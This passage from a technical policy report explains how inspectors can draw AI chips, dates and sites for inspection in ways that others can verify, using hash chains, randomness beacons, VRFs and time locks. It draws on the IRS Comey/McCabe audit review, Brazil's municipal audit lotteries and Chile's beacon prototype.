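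His remedy is a hash chain. Before the draw, the administrator picks a secret number, hashes it perhaps 20 times in succession, and publishes only the last result. When the committee needs more names, the administrator reveals the second-to-last result, and the program combines it with the original random input to select from the people who remain. Anyone can check the revealed value by hashing it once and comparing the output with the published result. The administrator can't choose the secret number to target anyone, because the chain is fixed before the public random numbers appear.

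For chips, keeping the reserves secret matters less than limiting excuses for skipping a selected chip. If 1% of chips are implicated, a reserve has a 99% chance of not being implicated, whether or not the operator can foresee which chip it will be. Secrecy does stop the operator from preparing the reserves, but an inspector who held the chain would know which chips came next and could call working chips unreadable until it reached one it wanted. Both sides should therefore have to confirm a fault before the inspector moves on to a reserve.

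#### Errors in the list

Henrik's warning applies directly to operators. If a wrong entry cancelled the draw, an operator could plant a duplicate or omit a chip in every list and report the error only after an unfavourable result. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* stated in 2025 that a valid complaint about a missing volunteer would require new seeds if it arrived after the first lottery result. The chair had also moved all the lotteries to after the deadline for complaints, so the case was unlikely to arise. Under the same rule, an operator could leave out one chip so that it could force a new draw if needed. It is safer to keep the list and its numbering unchanged, examine every omitted chip, and decide separately whether the omission was a violation.

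#### Accidents that the rules don't cover

Eastlake is probably right that something unforeseen will eventually happen. In 2006 the second draw had to replace the first because a committee has only ten seats, but inspectors can examine both samples. If the operator has a 10% chance of escaping detection in a fair draw, replacing a sample it dislikes raises that chance to 19%. Examining both samples instead lowers it to 1%, so the operator has no reason to invent an accident that forces a second draw.

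An inspector might still invent a reason to take a second sample, since that roughly doubles the chance of selecting a particular chip. The agreement should therefore allow only one extra sample per inspection and specify, before the first draw, which future random number would select it.

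## When to draw and when to tell the operator

If the seed is public, anyone can run the selection program, so the operator can find out which chips to prepare as soon as the inspector knows which to examine. Outsiders can also check the draw at once. If the inspector keeps the result secret until arrival, the operator gets no warning, but outsiders have to wait for proof that the draw was fair.

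### Four events and the time between them

Suppose the operator closes its list at 18:00 on Sunday, the random number appears at noon on Monday, and inspectors enter the data centre at 10:00 on Tuesday. A public draw would give the operator 22 hours' notice. With a secret draw, the operator would learn the selection when the inspectors arrived and have only the few minutes they need to walk to the racks.

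| Interval | What could go wrong | Sensible length |
|---|---|---|
| List closes → seed appears | Chips fail and the list goes out of date | A few hours, to time-stamp and publish the commitment |
| Seed appears → operator learns the choice | The inspector's staff leak the choice, or the inspector drops it | Zero in a public draw, otherwise as short as travel allows |
| Operator learns the choice → inspectors reach the chips | The operator prepares the chips | Minutes |

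The operator should close a new list every week, whether or not a visit follows. If it closed a list only when an inspection was due, it would know on Sunday that inspectors were coming.

An operator can wipe a chip's memory in seconds and change its firmware in a little longer. Shavit warns that an operator might run its chips without the required logging software and install it just before an inspection, so he suggests making chips attest earlier that they have the right version. Replacing chips takes even longer, but may be safer for the operator because tampering with them usually leaves damage.

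Even a fraction of a second's notice can matter. In Shavit's design, the firmware copies the weights at random moments because an operator that knew the moment could put fake weights in memory first. He considered having a server that the inspector trusts order the copies, but the operator could then delay the server's signal while swapping the weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, which it considers feasible within two years. Inspectors would also have access to cameras pointed at the chips inside. An operator that learned the selection a day early would then struggle to swap hardware unnoticed. Cameras don't show changes to software, though, so short notice would still be useful.

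*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates surprise inspections of data centres as possible now, though labour-intensive. It also describes an auditing framework whose highest level, which includes short-notice inspections, is not yet feasible. That level also requires destructive testing of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, so the short-notice inspections may not be what makes it infeasible.

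### Sixty servers and five teams

Inspectors can't reach every chip at once. If the draw selects chips in 60 servers and five teams each need 30 minutes per server, each team will spend six hours examining 12 servers. This pace is plausible, since a team of three would match Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, or about four per working day.

If the inspectors hand over all 60 identifiers when they arrive, the operator has no time to prepare the first five servers but five and a half hours to prepare the last five. Releasing the identifiers in batches gives the operator less time to prepare. The table assumes that the operator needs an hour to prepare a server and has enough staff to work on many at once. It also assumes that one in ten of the data centre's many thousands of servers took part in a forbidden run.

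| Identifiers released at a time | Longest wait | Average wait | Servers the operator can prepare | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5½ hours | 2¾ hours | 50 | 35% |
| 20 | 1½ hours | 45 minutes | 30 | 4% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | None | None | 0 | 0.2% |

Batches of ten are as good as batches of five here only because preparation takes an hour. If it took 20 minutes, the operator could prepare half of each batch of ten, and its chance of escape would return to 4%. Batches matter more for larger samples, because examining 771 chips in separate servers would take about 77 hours at the same pace.

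If the operator sends the chips to a neutral site instead, the notice period lasts until an inspector at the gate seals them. The agreement could set a deadline for each batch, such as 15 minutes.

### Drawing in public after the inspectors arrive

Batches help only if the operator can't work out the later ones in advance. One seed for the whole sample would reveal all 60 servers at once. The simplest solution is to draw each batch with a new random number, generated only once the teams are ready for that batch. drand's quicknet publishes one every three seconds, so the inspectors could draw five servers, examine them, and then draw five more. Nobody has to keep a secret, and outsiders can check each batch immediately.

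The team leader must name the round before it appears, for example "the first round after 10:15". A leader who could pick a round afterwards would need about 130 rounds, or six and a half minutes, to find one that selected a particular chip in a draw of 771 from 100,000. The teams should be inside the hall before the round appears. Otherwise, a guard who can't find the key could give the operator time to prepare. They should also bring their own connection to the beacon, because the operator couldn't forge a signed number but could delay one passing through its network and read it first.

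Inspectors can't use this method to choose where to go, because they have to know that before they travel. It is also awkward if they need to bring special equipment for the selected chips. In both cases, they need a draw whose result they know and the operator doesn't.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) is a hash function with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can compute the output, but the holder can also produce a proof that anyone with the matching public key can use to check it. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, published by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues in 2023 as RFC 9381, gives detailed specifications. It comes from a research group and isn't an official internet standard, but programmers can implement it as written.

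For a draw of chips, the steps are as follows.

1. The inspector creates a secret key and registers the matching public key in a public archive.
2. The operator closes its list and publishes the commitment.
3. A beacon publishes the pulse that the rule named in advance.
4. The inspector joins the list commitment, the pulse and the batch number, and computes the VRF's output for this input. That output is the seed for the selection program.
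5. The inspector travels to the data centre without telling anyone the result.
6. On arrival, the inspector publishes the proof for the first batch. The operator checks it, obtains the same seed and computes the same selection.
7. The inspector publishes the next proof when the teams are ready for the next batch.

Publishing the proof for one batch doesn't reveal later batches. Goldberg and colleagues require the output for a new input to look random to anyone without the key, even someone who has seen the outputs and proofs for many other inputs.

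If the operator steals the key, the pulse stops it from computing the selection before closing its list. Otherwise, the operator could try different salts until the result was harmless. It can still learn the selection early, but only after it can no longer change the list.

#### How the proof works

The version most suitable for inspections uses elliptic curves, as drand does. Ordinary numbers show the arithmetic, though they would hide nothing.

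Suppose the secret key is *x* = 5 and the public starting value is *B* = 3. The public key is then *Y* = *xB* = 15. If the input hashes to *H* = 7, the inspector computes Γ = *xH* = 35 and hashes Γ to get the output.

The inspector now has to prove that the same *x* links *B* to *Y* and *H* to Γ, without revealing *x*. The inspector picks a secret number *k*, say 4, and computes *kB* = 12 and *kH* = 28. The inspector then hashes these with *Y*, *H* and Γ to get a number *c*, say 2, and computes *s* = *k* + *cx* = 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. The proof consists of Γ, *c* and *s*.

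Anyone can check it by computing

*sB* − *cY* = 14 × 3 − 2 × 15 = 12

*sH* − *cΓ* = 14 × 7 − 2 × 35 = 28

and confirming that these results, hashed with *Y*, *H* and Γ, give 2 again. If the inspector had claimed that Γ was 36, the second line would give 26 and the hash wouldn't match. On one of the curves that Goldberg and colleagues specify, the whole proof takes up 80 bytes, short enough to read out over the telephone.

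The number *k* needs as much protection as the key, because someone who learned that *k* was 4 could subtract it from 14, divide by 2 and get the key. Goldberg and colleagues warn that even a slightly predictable *k* can expose the key after several proofs, so the inspector's software should generate *k* exactly as they specify.

### How an inspector could still cheat

A VRF gives one output for each combination of key and input, so an inspector who wants to target a chip has to be able to choose the key or the input.

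An inspector who can register a key after the pulse appears can try about 130 keys in private and register the one that selects the chip they want. The archive must therefore have the key before the operator closes the list. The inspector should register one key and one reserve, with a rule for when the reserve takes over. Otherwise, the inspector could claim to have lost a key whenever its result was disappointing.

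A subtler danger is that the inspector could deliberately build a bad key. Goldberg and colleagues also specify a version based on RSA, an older type of cryptography. With a bad RSA key, the same input may have more than one valid output, and the inspector could choose between them. The elliptic-curve version prevents this as long as the curve and the starting value *B* come from the published specification and not from the inspector. The operator should also turn on the optional key check, which needs to run only once per key and keeps the output unpredictable even if the inspector chose the key maliciously.

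Hiding draws is harder to prevent, because nobody else knows that a secret draw has taken place. If the inspector can decide afterwards which pulse counts, a beacon that publishes every minute gives them 130 chances in a little over two hours to get a draw they like. For plans that aren't published beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend using the pulse at noon universal time, on the first of the month if possible, so that nobody can search for a convenient one. Anyone who uses another time should explain why.

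An inspector could also keep to the right pulse but cancel visits. A corrupt one might compute the selection, see that it includes a chip from a friendly company's forbidden run, and report that the team has flu. Four rules would stop this:

- Every closed list gets exactly one draw, using the pulse named for that list.
- The inspector publishes the proof for every draw by a fixed date, even if no visit took place.
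- A postponed visit keeps its original selection.
- At the end of the year, the inspector retires the secret key and publishes it, so that anyone can recompute all of that year's draws.

A missing proof should count against the inspector, just as a refusal to open a commitment counts against the operator. Publishing the key also reveals draws the inspector never mentioned, because the lists and pulses are already public.

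### Sealed envelopes

An inspector could instead put the names of the selected chips in a sealed envelope, or publish a salted hash of them, and reveal them on arrival. But committing to a selection this way doesn't by itself show that the choice was random.

A better method is for the inspector to commit to a secret random string before the operator closes its list. The pulse appears after the list closes, and the seed is the hash of the string, the list commitment and the pulse. Only the inspector can compute the seed until they arrive and reveal the string, which lets everyone check the result.

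For a single draw, this does everything a VRF does, using only a hash function. It is easier to explain and gives programmers fewer ways to make a mistake. A VRF is more convenient for many draws because one registered key covers them all, whereas this method needs a new string for each draw and each batch. A Merkle tree makes the strings manageable. The inspector could put a year's strings in its leaves, publish the top value in January, and open one leaf at a time, much as North Korea would open its declaration site by site in the scheme by Philippe and colleagues. Both methods share the weakness that the inspector can refuse to open.

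### Time-lock encryption

Time-lock encryption removes that power by making a message readable at a set time, even if its author no longer wants it read. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) showed how to do this with drand. The sender encrypts the message for a future drand round, and that round's signature unlocks it. drand's members don't have to do anything extra or know that the message exists.

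To use ordinary numbers again, suppose drand's secret key is 5 and the future round's number hashes to 7, so the signature on that round will be 35. The sender picks a secret number, 3, and publishes it in a disguised form. The sender also knows drand's public key, which is a disguised 5. An operation called a pairing lets the sender multiply 3, the disguised 5 and 7 to get 105, which encrypts the message. Once the signature appears, anyone can pair the disguised 3 with 35 and also get 105. Before then, nobody can compute 35 unless enough drand members act together. Gailly and colleagues put that threshold at 13 of the 23 servers then in the network.

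If the selection is locked until the inspectors' scheduled arrival and their flight is four hours late, the message opens anyway and the operator gets four hours' notice. Unlocking the batches at half-hour intervals causes a similar problem. If servers take 40 minutes each instead of 30, the teams fall further behind with every batch, and the operator has 110 minutes to prepare the last five servers. Readers also need to know which round unlocks the message, so a message locked until 10:00 on Tuesday would announce the visit.

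Time locks work better as a backstop. The inspector still opens each batch by hand, but also publishes a copy of the secret key when registering the VRF key. This copy is locked until the end of the year. The inspector then can't hide a draw by claiming to have lost the key. If the inspector locked up a false key, everyone would find out at the end of the year, because it wouldn't match the public key. If outsiders shouldn't see which chips were chosen, the inspector can encrypt the secret key for the operator and an agreed referee before locking it.

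An older kind of time lock hides the message behind a long computation. *Public randomness and randomness beacons*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, describes commitments that their author can open quickly and anyone else can open slowly. These don't depend on drand's members, but their timing is unreliable. Gailly and colleagues recall a puzzle that Ron Rivest set in 1999 and expected to last 35 years. It was solved in 2019 by two independent methods, one taking three and a half years on an ordinary processor and the other two months on specialised hardware. An error of that size would ruin a lock meant to open on arrival, but it would matter less for a backstop with a wide enough margin.

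A powerful enough quantum computer could open drand's time locks early, as Gailly and colleagues acknowledge. It could also compute an elliptic-curve VRF's secret key from the public one. Salted hashes do not have this weakness, which is another reason to prefer sealed strings where they are practical.

### Leaks by insiders

In a secret draw, the inspector's own staff are the main risk. Anyone with the key can compute the selection once the pulse appears, and in the example above they have 22 hours to sell it. Outsiders who check the proof later won't be able to tell from it that the selection was sold.

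A beacon employee is less dangerous here than in a public draw, because leaking the pulse early doesn't help the operator, who still lacks the inspector's key. But an employee who has that key could try different pulses until one selected a particular chip, so the rule should use a drand round, which nobody can vary.

Nobody needs to know the selection until the teams are at the racks, so the inspectorate can reduce the risk from its own staff by keeping the key in a locked device that the team leader switches on there. Two officials could also each hold part of the key, as drand's members do, so that neither could learn the selection or produce the proof alone.

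Inspectors can also look for signs of a leak afterwards. Suppose the data centre's logs show that the operator restarted 1% of all its servers during the day before the visit. Inspectors would then expect none or one of the 60 selected servers to be among those restarted. Six or more would occur by chance in only about one in 30,000 visits. An operator could disguise its preparations by restarting thousands of other servers too, but that would interrupt its work and look strange.

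### Drawing the date and the site

An operator that knows the date of an inspection can finish a forbidden run and clean up beforehand, even if it doesn't know which chips the inspectors will choose. Picking one random day in each quarter helps, but only until the visit. If inspectors come on the 20th day, the operator has about 70 safe days left.

A daily draw avoids this. Each noon, the inspector computes a VRF output from the current list and the day's pulse, and visits the next morning if the output is divisible by 90. Visits then happen every 90 days on average, and a recent visit doesn't make the next one any less likely. But about 13% of the gaps between visits would be longer than 180 days. An agreement could add a visit on a secretly drawn date whenever a gap reached, say, 120 days. At the end of the year, the inspector's proofs for all 365 days would show that no visit was added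 or skipped.

Smaller, more frequent visits also catch violations sooner. Shavit's 771 inspections a year come to about 63 every 30 days, and he suggests sampling on a rolling basis to catch a run before it finishes. But each visit has travel costs and interrupts the operator's work, so how often to visit depends partly on the budget.

The same secret draw can choose which site to inspect. Suppose an operator has three data centres with 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 chips. If each site's chance of selection matches its share of the chips, and inspectors always examine 300 chips at the chosen site, every chip has the same 0.3% chance of selection. But an operator that keeps its forbidden run in the smallest data centre has at least a 90% chance of avoiding detection on any single visit. Inspectors would need 22 visits to bring the chance of never selecting that site below 10%, compared with six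 if all three sites were equally likely. Equal chances by site are therefore better when examining 300 chips is enough to expose a run at any of the three, even though each chip in the largest data centre is then less likely to be selected.

Operators may resist a random choice of site. Philippe and colleagues note that American confidence would increase if inspectors could pick North Korean sites at random, but that North Korea might prefer to start with the sites it considers least sensitive. A company might offer its oldest data centre first. That could be a reasonable way to build trust during a trial period, but it wouldn't show whether the company was running something forbidden elsewhere.

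If the agreement allows surprise visits, the inspectors can draw the date and site in secret, then hold a public draw for the chips once they are inside. A leak before the visit would reveal that they were coming, but not which chips they would examine.

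## Showing that no one was targeted

When the parties publish the record of a draw, anyone can confirm that the chosen chips follow from the list, the seed and the rule. That should satisfy an operator who thinks the inspector slipped a chip into the sample, but it won't satisfy one who thinks the inspector keeps singling out its company.

An inspectorate that oversees three companies could visit only one of them, 12 times in a row. Even if it drew 60 chips by the published rule on each visit, and every draw passed every check, it would still have targeted that company, because it did not choose the company by lot.

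| Suspicion | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The inspector added a chip to the sample | Recomputing the draw |
| The inspector tried several seeds | A rule, published beforehand, that names the random source and the time |
| The list leaves out some chips | Sales records and a look around the building |
| The weights bear hardest on one company | Each company's chance per chip, calculated before the draw |
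| Inspectors keep returning to one site | A draw for the site, or published reasons |
| Inspectors examine one company's chips more harshly | The same written test for every chip |

### The Comey and McCabe tax audits

In July 2022 the New York Times reported that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited James Comey's tax return for 2017 and Andrew McCabe's for 2019. Both men had led the FBI, McCabe as acting director, and both had angered President Trump over the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, according to Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022). The audits were part of the National Research Program, which examines randomly selected returns in unusual detail to measure how well people comply with tax law. A former head of the IRS compared such an audit to a lightning strike and thought two audits so close together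 looked suspicious.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration investigated and issued a report that December. The Trusted Professional's *TIGTA Report* quotes the main findings. The IRS had selected the original samples at random, and the programs contained no malicious code that would force anyone's selection. A contractor who had not worked on those samples repeated the process with the recorded seeds, rebuilt each week's selection file, compared the files return by return and found that they matched.

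The IRS cut its samples from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 because it didn't have the resources to audit them all. Staff made the cut with new seeds that they hadn't recorded beforehand. The inspector general found no misconduct but warned that someone could have picked seeds that kept particular taxpayers in the sample. It reportedly passed the matter to its investigators.

Someone could easily have steered the cut by trying different seeds. If every return had the same chance of staying in the sample, that chance was about 37%, so keeping a particular person in would have taken about three seeds on average. In *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits*, Eric Toder, a former Treasury official, told The Hill that nobody could definitively rule this out, though he was 99.99% sure there had been no foul play. An IRS statistician replied that the risk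 was theoretical and that the report contained no evidence of improper selection. Both are probably right, but a recorded seed would have made the argument unnecessary.

Inspectors of AI chips could face the same shortage of time. If they draw 771 chips and then find they can examine only 300, they should examine the first 300 in the order the program produced them. As long as this rule is set in advance, they need no second seed and nobody can choose which chips to skip.

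The inspector general also found a programming error dating from 2010. For most returns, the program had jumped back to an earlier place in its file of random numbers instead of moving on to the next number, so some of the returns it selected were not the ones the sampling plan called for. The contractor's files matched anyway. Repeating a selection therefore shows that the process is repeatable, but checking that it follows the published rule requires a separate program based on that rule.

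#### How unlikely was it?

The IRS's selection gave people with higher incomes a greater chance of being audited. According to Law & Crime's *IRS Watchdog Clears Ex-Commissioner of Impropriety in 'Random' Audits of Trump Foes*, the group most likely to be selected had a 1 in 138 chance for 2017 and a 1 in 202 chance for 2019. If Comey and McCabe both belonged to that group, the chance that Comey would be selected for 2017 and McCabe for 2019 was about 1 in 28,000.

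That figure overstates the coincidence, because audits of any two of the president's prominent critics would have made news. If 50 such critics had been in the same group, the chance of at least two being audited over those two years would have been about 12%. How damning the result looks depends on how many critics are counted, and nobody chose that number in advance.

Interviews added some reassurance, as the inspector general found no evidence that anyone in the Trump administration had directed the IRS to target a taxpayer through the programme, according to Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds*. But because tax returns are confidential, neither Comey nor McCabe could have repeated the selection himself. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a proposal that would let travellers check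 their own selection. The airport security agency would commit to a secret before officials rolled dice in public, and travellers could later confirm that chance had picked them. An operator can have the same assurance about its chips, since it already holds the full list.

### Brazil's public lotteries

In 2003, Brazil began using public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. The federal comptroller's office (CGU) first drew 26 municipalities and soon moved to 60 every two to four months. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*). The average municipality had a 1.3% chance of being drawn in each lottery.

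The office also randomly selected much of what the auditors examined. After drawing a municipality, it drew projects to inspect there, such as the building of a school, and sent a team of 10 to 15 people. If the auditors saw clear evidence of corruption in another project, they had to tell the central office and could examine that project only if the office issued a new order.

Because municipalities were chosen at random, researchers could compare those that had been audited before with those having their first audit. Avis and colleagues found about 8% less corruption in municipalities with an earlier audit, and an audit made later legal action 20% more likely. They also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of local purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about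 20%. Announcing the odds didn't undermine the audits, because no mayor knew which municipalities would be chosen.

#### The rule for 2016

CGU's *Portaria nº 940, de 25 de maio de 2016* (2016) set out a draw of 70 municipalities that anyone with a computer could repeat.

1. Take the last four digits of the first and second prizes in the federal lottery held just before the event, and join them. For prizes 10036 and 60858, this gives 00360858, so the seed is 360,858.
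2. Enter the seed in version 3.3.0 of R, a free statistics program, using a named random number generator in its 64-bit form.
3. Generate one number between 0 and 1 for each municipality, in the order of the list on the office's website.
4. In each state, select the municipalities with the lowest numbers until the state's quota is full. If two tie, take the first in alphabetical order.

The rule also gave each state's quota and named 74 municipalities that were exempt because of recent audits. The office announced the event for 2 June in Brasília and let the public attend.

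The rule still left two ways to cheat. It took the seed from the last lottery before the event, so officials who disliked a result could have postponed the event until after another lottery. Specifying the lottery by number would have prevented this. The list of municipalities was also on the office's own website, and the rule didn't require a hash or an outside copy, so anyone able to edit the page after the lottery could have reordered the list, much as the operator swapped G and H in the ten-chip example.

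The eligible list mattered more than either gap. Federal officials had divided each state into sectors along its main travel routes, and the draw covered only municipalities in "sectors 1 and 2". A mayor in sector 3 had no chance of an audit in that round, however random the draw was. Saving travel is a good reason for such a limit, but someone who wanted to protect a particular mayor could have given the same reason.

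### Chile's prototype

Chile's comptroller has used public pulses from the University of Chile's randomness beacon to select public employees for audit, at least in a working prototype. Gómez, Hevia and Ortiz explain in *Random UChile* that the comptroller previously used a closed method and could not show that its choices were random, so critics could have dismissed the results as political persecution.

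Constanza Csori built it with the comptroller's staff for her 2019 thesis, *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness*. Her software produces each selection together with a "verification bundle", a file that a second program can check. Another layer protects private information used in the selection. Both accounts describe a prototype, so the Chilean work is evidence that such a system can work inside an audit agency, but not yet that it can withstand years of routine use and political pressure.

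Gómez and colleagues also used the beacon to help choose about 400 people for a public discussion of national issues. They drew 30,000 city blocks and published the result, then drew the individual homes privately to protect the residents. An auditor with permission could still have checked the seed for the second draw. Chip inspectors could similarly publish the name of the chosen data centre and the proofs, but show the serial numbers only to the operator and an agreed referee.

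### How weights can single out a group

Giving every chip the same chance of being selected is simple, but inspectors may want to give some chips a higher chance. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, divided into three groups, and inspectors will examine 60 of the chips.

- Group A has 80,000 chips that run finished models for ordinary customers.
- Group B has 19,000 chips in large training clusters.
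- Group C has 1,000 chips that a single start-up rents.

A forbidden training run seems most likely in the large clusters, so the agreement gives each chip in B a weight of 3 and every other chip a weight of 1. The total weight is 80,000 + 3 × 19,000 + 1,000 = 138,000. Each chip in A gets one number between 1 and 80,000, each chip in B gets three numbers between 80,001 and 137,000, and each chip in C gets one number between 137,001 and 138,000.

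The selection program then works as before, except that it divides each hash by 138,000 instead of by the number of chips. A result of 100,000 is the 20,000th number in B's range. Dividing 20,000 by three and rounding up gives B's 6,667th chip.

Now someone proposes to raise the weight of C.

| Weights for A, B and C | Expected from A | Expected from B | Expected from C | Chance of at least one from C |
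|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 48.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1, 3, 1 | 34.8 | 24.8 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 1, 3, 3 | 34.3 | 24.4 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising C's weight from 1 to 3 increases the chance that inspectors will open one of the start-up's chips from 35% to 73%. The change sounds harmless, since the start-up trains models too and B already has that weight. It also hardly affects the rest of the sample, with A and B each losing less than half a chip on average. A weight of 10 makes it almost certain that inspectors will open one of the start-up's chips, and draws with any of these weights would pass a public check.

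An operator should therefore calculate each customer's chance of inspection per chip before accepting a set of weights. The agreement can help by tying weights to properties that any company's chips might have, limiting the highest weight to perhaps three times the lowest, and delaying any change by several months. Someone still has to read the wording carefully, because a category such as "chips rented in blocks of 900 to 1,100" covers only the start-up without naming it.

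Publishing the weights also shows the operator where a forbidden run is least likely to be inspected. If the run uses 1,000 chips in B, tripling B's weight cuts its chance of escape from 55% to 27%, but if the operator moves the run to A, the same weights raise that chance to 65%. Weighting makes sense only where the operator can't easily move the run, for instance because only the large clusters have fast enough connections between chips.

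#### Weights based on private information

An operator may not want to reveal the facts behind the weights, such as which customer uses which chips. Prompted by the Chilean project, NIST describes a random draw that picks officials for financial audits, in which each official's risk score depends on private details, perhaps salary and years in the job. The agency running the draw commits to these details and gives zero-knowledge proofs that it applied the published formula, that the scores add up to 1 and that no name appears twice.

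A running total then turns the scores into ranges. With three officials whose scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the beacon gives 0.37, the draw selects the second official, because 0.37 lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The agency proves that the selection is correct without publishing the scores.

The details may be false, as with the chemical plants' declarations. An operator that labels a training cluster as customer service will get a valid proof of the wrong weight.

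### What to do with a tip

Suppose an informer tells the inspectors that the start-up's 1,000 chips took part in a forbidden run. The inspectors could ignore the tip and draw all 60 chips at random with equal chances, keep a separate quota of ten chips that they may pick freely, or publish a weight of 10 for group C and 1 for everything else. The table assumes that every chip in the run carries a revealing record.

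| Rule | Chance of catching a run in C | Chance of catching an equally large run elsewhere | When the operator learns of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw all 60 with equal chances | 45% | 45% | Never |
| Draw 50 with equal chances, pick ten from C | 100% | 40% | When inspectors ask for the ten |
| Draw all 60, with weight 10 for C | 99.7% | 42% | When the weights appear, before the draw |

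On these figures, the weighted draw works nearly as well as the quota. But inspectors have to publish the weights before the random number appears, and an operator that sees a sudden increase in C's weight can clean up its records or move the run. The quota lets inspectors keep their suspicion secret until they are in the building.

#### Openly targeted checks

A quota also protects the random part of the sample. Inspectors who receive a good tip but have no legitimate way to use it will be tempted to rig a "random" visit to find the right chip. If even one such case became known, operators would have reason to doubt every earlier draw that nobody could recompute. Inspectors should label each chip as randomly drawn or deliberately picked, which would avoid the kind of confusion that the infected fruit caused.

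The labels matter for the statistics too. Suppose one chip in 100 took part in a forbidden run, including all ten picked chips but none of the 50 drawn ones. Someone who counted the two groups together would report that one chip in six was implicated.

Brazil's rules have kept the two methods separate. CGU's *Portaria nº 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* (2015) allowed CGU to choose places for each round of audits either by public lottery or by a "vulnerability matrix", which scored them on factors such as transparency and the amount of money involved. CGU had to publish the matrix on its website. A mayor could then see which method had been used to select the town.

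#### The risk to informers

The main objection to open targeting is that it reveals intelligence. If only four employees knew about the run in group C and inspectors go straight to those racks, the operator has four suspects. Satellite images and intercepted messages can also lose their value once the other side works out how it was detected.

Inspectors can make tips harder to detect by using the quota on every visit. When they have no tip, they secretly choose a group at random and pick ten chips from it. Suppose one visit in ten follows a tip. With three groups, an operator that sees inspectors go to C could put the chance of a tip at about 25%. With 20 groups it would be about 69%, because inspectors without a tip would rarely choose C. This method therefore hides tips best when there are few groups, and it uses up inspections that could have been random. It may still be too weak when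 an informer's life is at stake, and inspectors might then do better not to act on the tip and to wait for the random draw.

A purely random rule avoids all this and would suit rivals who fear spying more than missed violations. For most agreements, it seems better to let inspectors choose a small quota of chips themselves, because officials with strong evidence of a forbidden run will probably act on it whatever the rule says. The quota has to be small because inspectors could fill it with the same competitor's chips every time, and a proof of randomness can't rule out targeting in those choices.

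### Which records to keep

The 2016 Brazilian rule is a good model for what the parties should write down before a draw, and the American case shows what happens when they omit one line. For chips, the file should contain:

- the signed rule, with any weights, exemptions and quotas, and the date on which each last changed;
- the list commitment and its time stamp;
- the random number, with the signatures or proofs that show where it came from;
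- the program, its version and the worked test example;
- every position the program produced, in order, including repeats and reserves;
- the result for each chip, with the time at which the operator learned of the choice and the time of the examination;
- every departure from the plan, such as a smaller sample or a postponed visit, with the name of the person who decided on it and the time of the decision.

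The last item, recording departures from the plan, needs the most discipline. Staff usually depart from a plan because they are short of time or money, which is also when they are least likely to write things down. A useful rule is that a departure doesn't take effect until its record is in the public archive.

Targeted checks need a separate record. Before each visit, the inspector can write down the reason for the check and publish a salted hash of it, then show the text to an agreed referee afterwards. This hides the reason from the operator while preventing the inspector from substituting a better one later. The operator should keep the complete list and its salts for as long as anyone may complain, because without them nobody can open the entries that the draw did not select.

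### Testing past draws for bias

Where seeds are missing, as in the cut to 4,000 tax returns, people can only check whether the selections look random. This takes far more evidence than recomputing a draw from its seed, which can immediately expose a single changed chip.

Suppose the inspector secretly doubles every group C chip's chance of being selected. On a visit that examines 60 chips, the expected number from C rises from 0.6 to 1.2, which nobody could notice. After 15 visits, a fair process would have selected about nine chips from C, and the biased one about 18. An auditor who raised the alarm at 15 or more chips from C would catch the bias about 80% of the time and accuse an honest inspector about 4% of the time. With one visit each quarter, collecting that evidence would take almost four years.

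Meanwhile, a fair draw can produce coincidences that look like targeting. Over the same 15 visits, it has about a 98% chance of selecting at least one of the 100,000 chips twice, and that chip's owner may well think they were targeted. Testing many groups causes a similar problem. If an auditor checks 20 independent groups and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a fair process will still look biased in at least one group 64% of the time.

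Avis and colleagues dealt with this by testing 15 characteristics together, comparing municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. One characteristic differed at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce one or two such differences. Taken together, differences as large as those they found would arise by chance about 30% of the time. This is decent evidence that the lotteries did not systematically favour some kinds of municipality, but the test couldn't detect whether somebody had spared a single friendly mayor.

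Any such test has to start from the published weights. Returns from wealthy Americans will be over-represented in the National Research Program because the IRS designed it that way, and chips in group B would be over-represented if they had a weight of 3.

Statistics are more useful for the choices that no draw covers, especially where the bias is large. If the inspectorate with three companies claimed to choose among them at random, five visits in a row to the same company would happen by chance once in 81 times. Twelve in a row would happen about once in 177,000 times, and the company could make its case without cryptography.

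## Two complete draws, worked through

In Patton and Podvig's main example, a state promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. Every six months it opens a randomly chosen empty silo to show that it is keeping the promise. It acts alone, without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Such a promise might suit China, which independent experts think has loaded only about 30 of its roughly 350 new silos. No state has tried the procedure. Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment, but *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), which covers projects up to October of that year, lists no trial.

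### Three hundred silos

Their worked example has seven steps.

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It writes a secret, numbered list of the 200 empty ones and adds ten random digits to each name as a salt. Line 138 reads "Silo D-96*8096460246".
3. It hashes each line with SHA-256 and publishes the first eight characters of every hash. Line 138 becomes 9967533a.
4. At 19:30 universal time on 17 June 2025, the University of Chile's beacon publishes a 512-bit number. The state divides the first 32 bits by 200, takes the remainder and adds one, which gives 142. The next 32 bits give 138.
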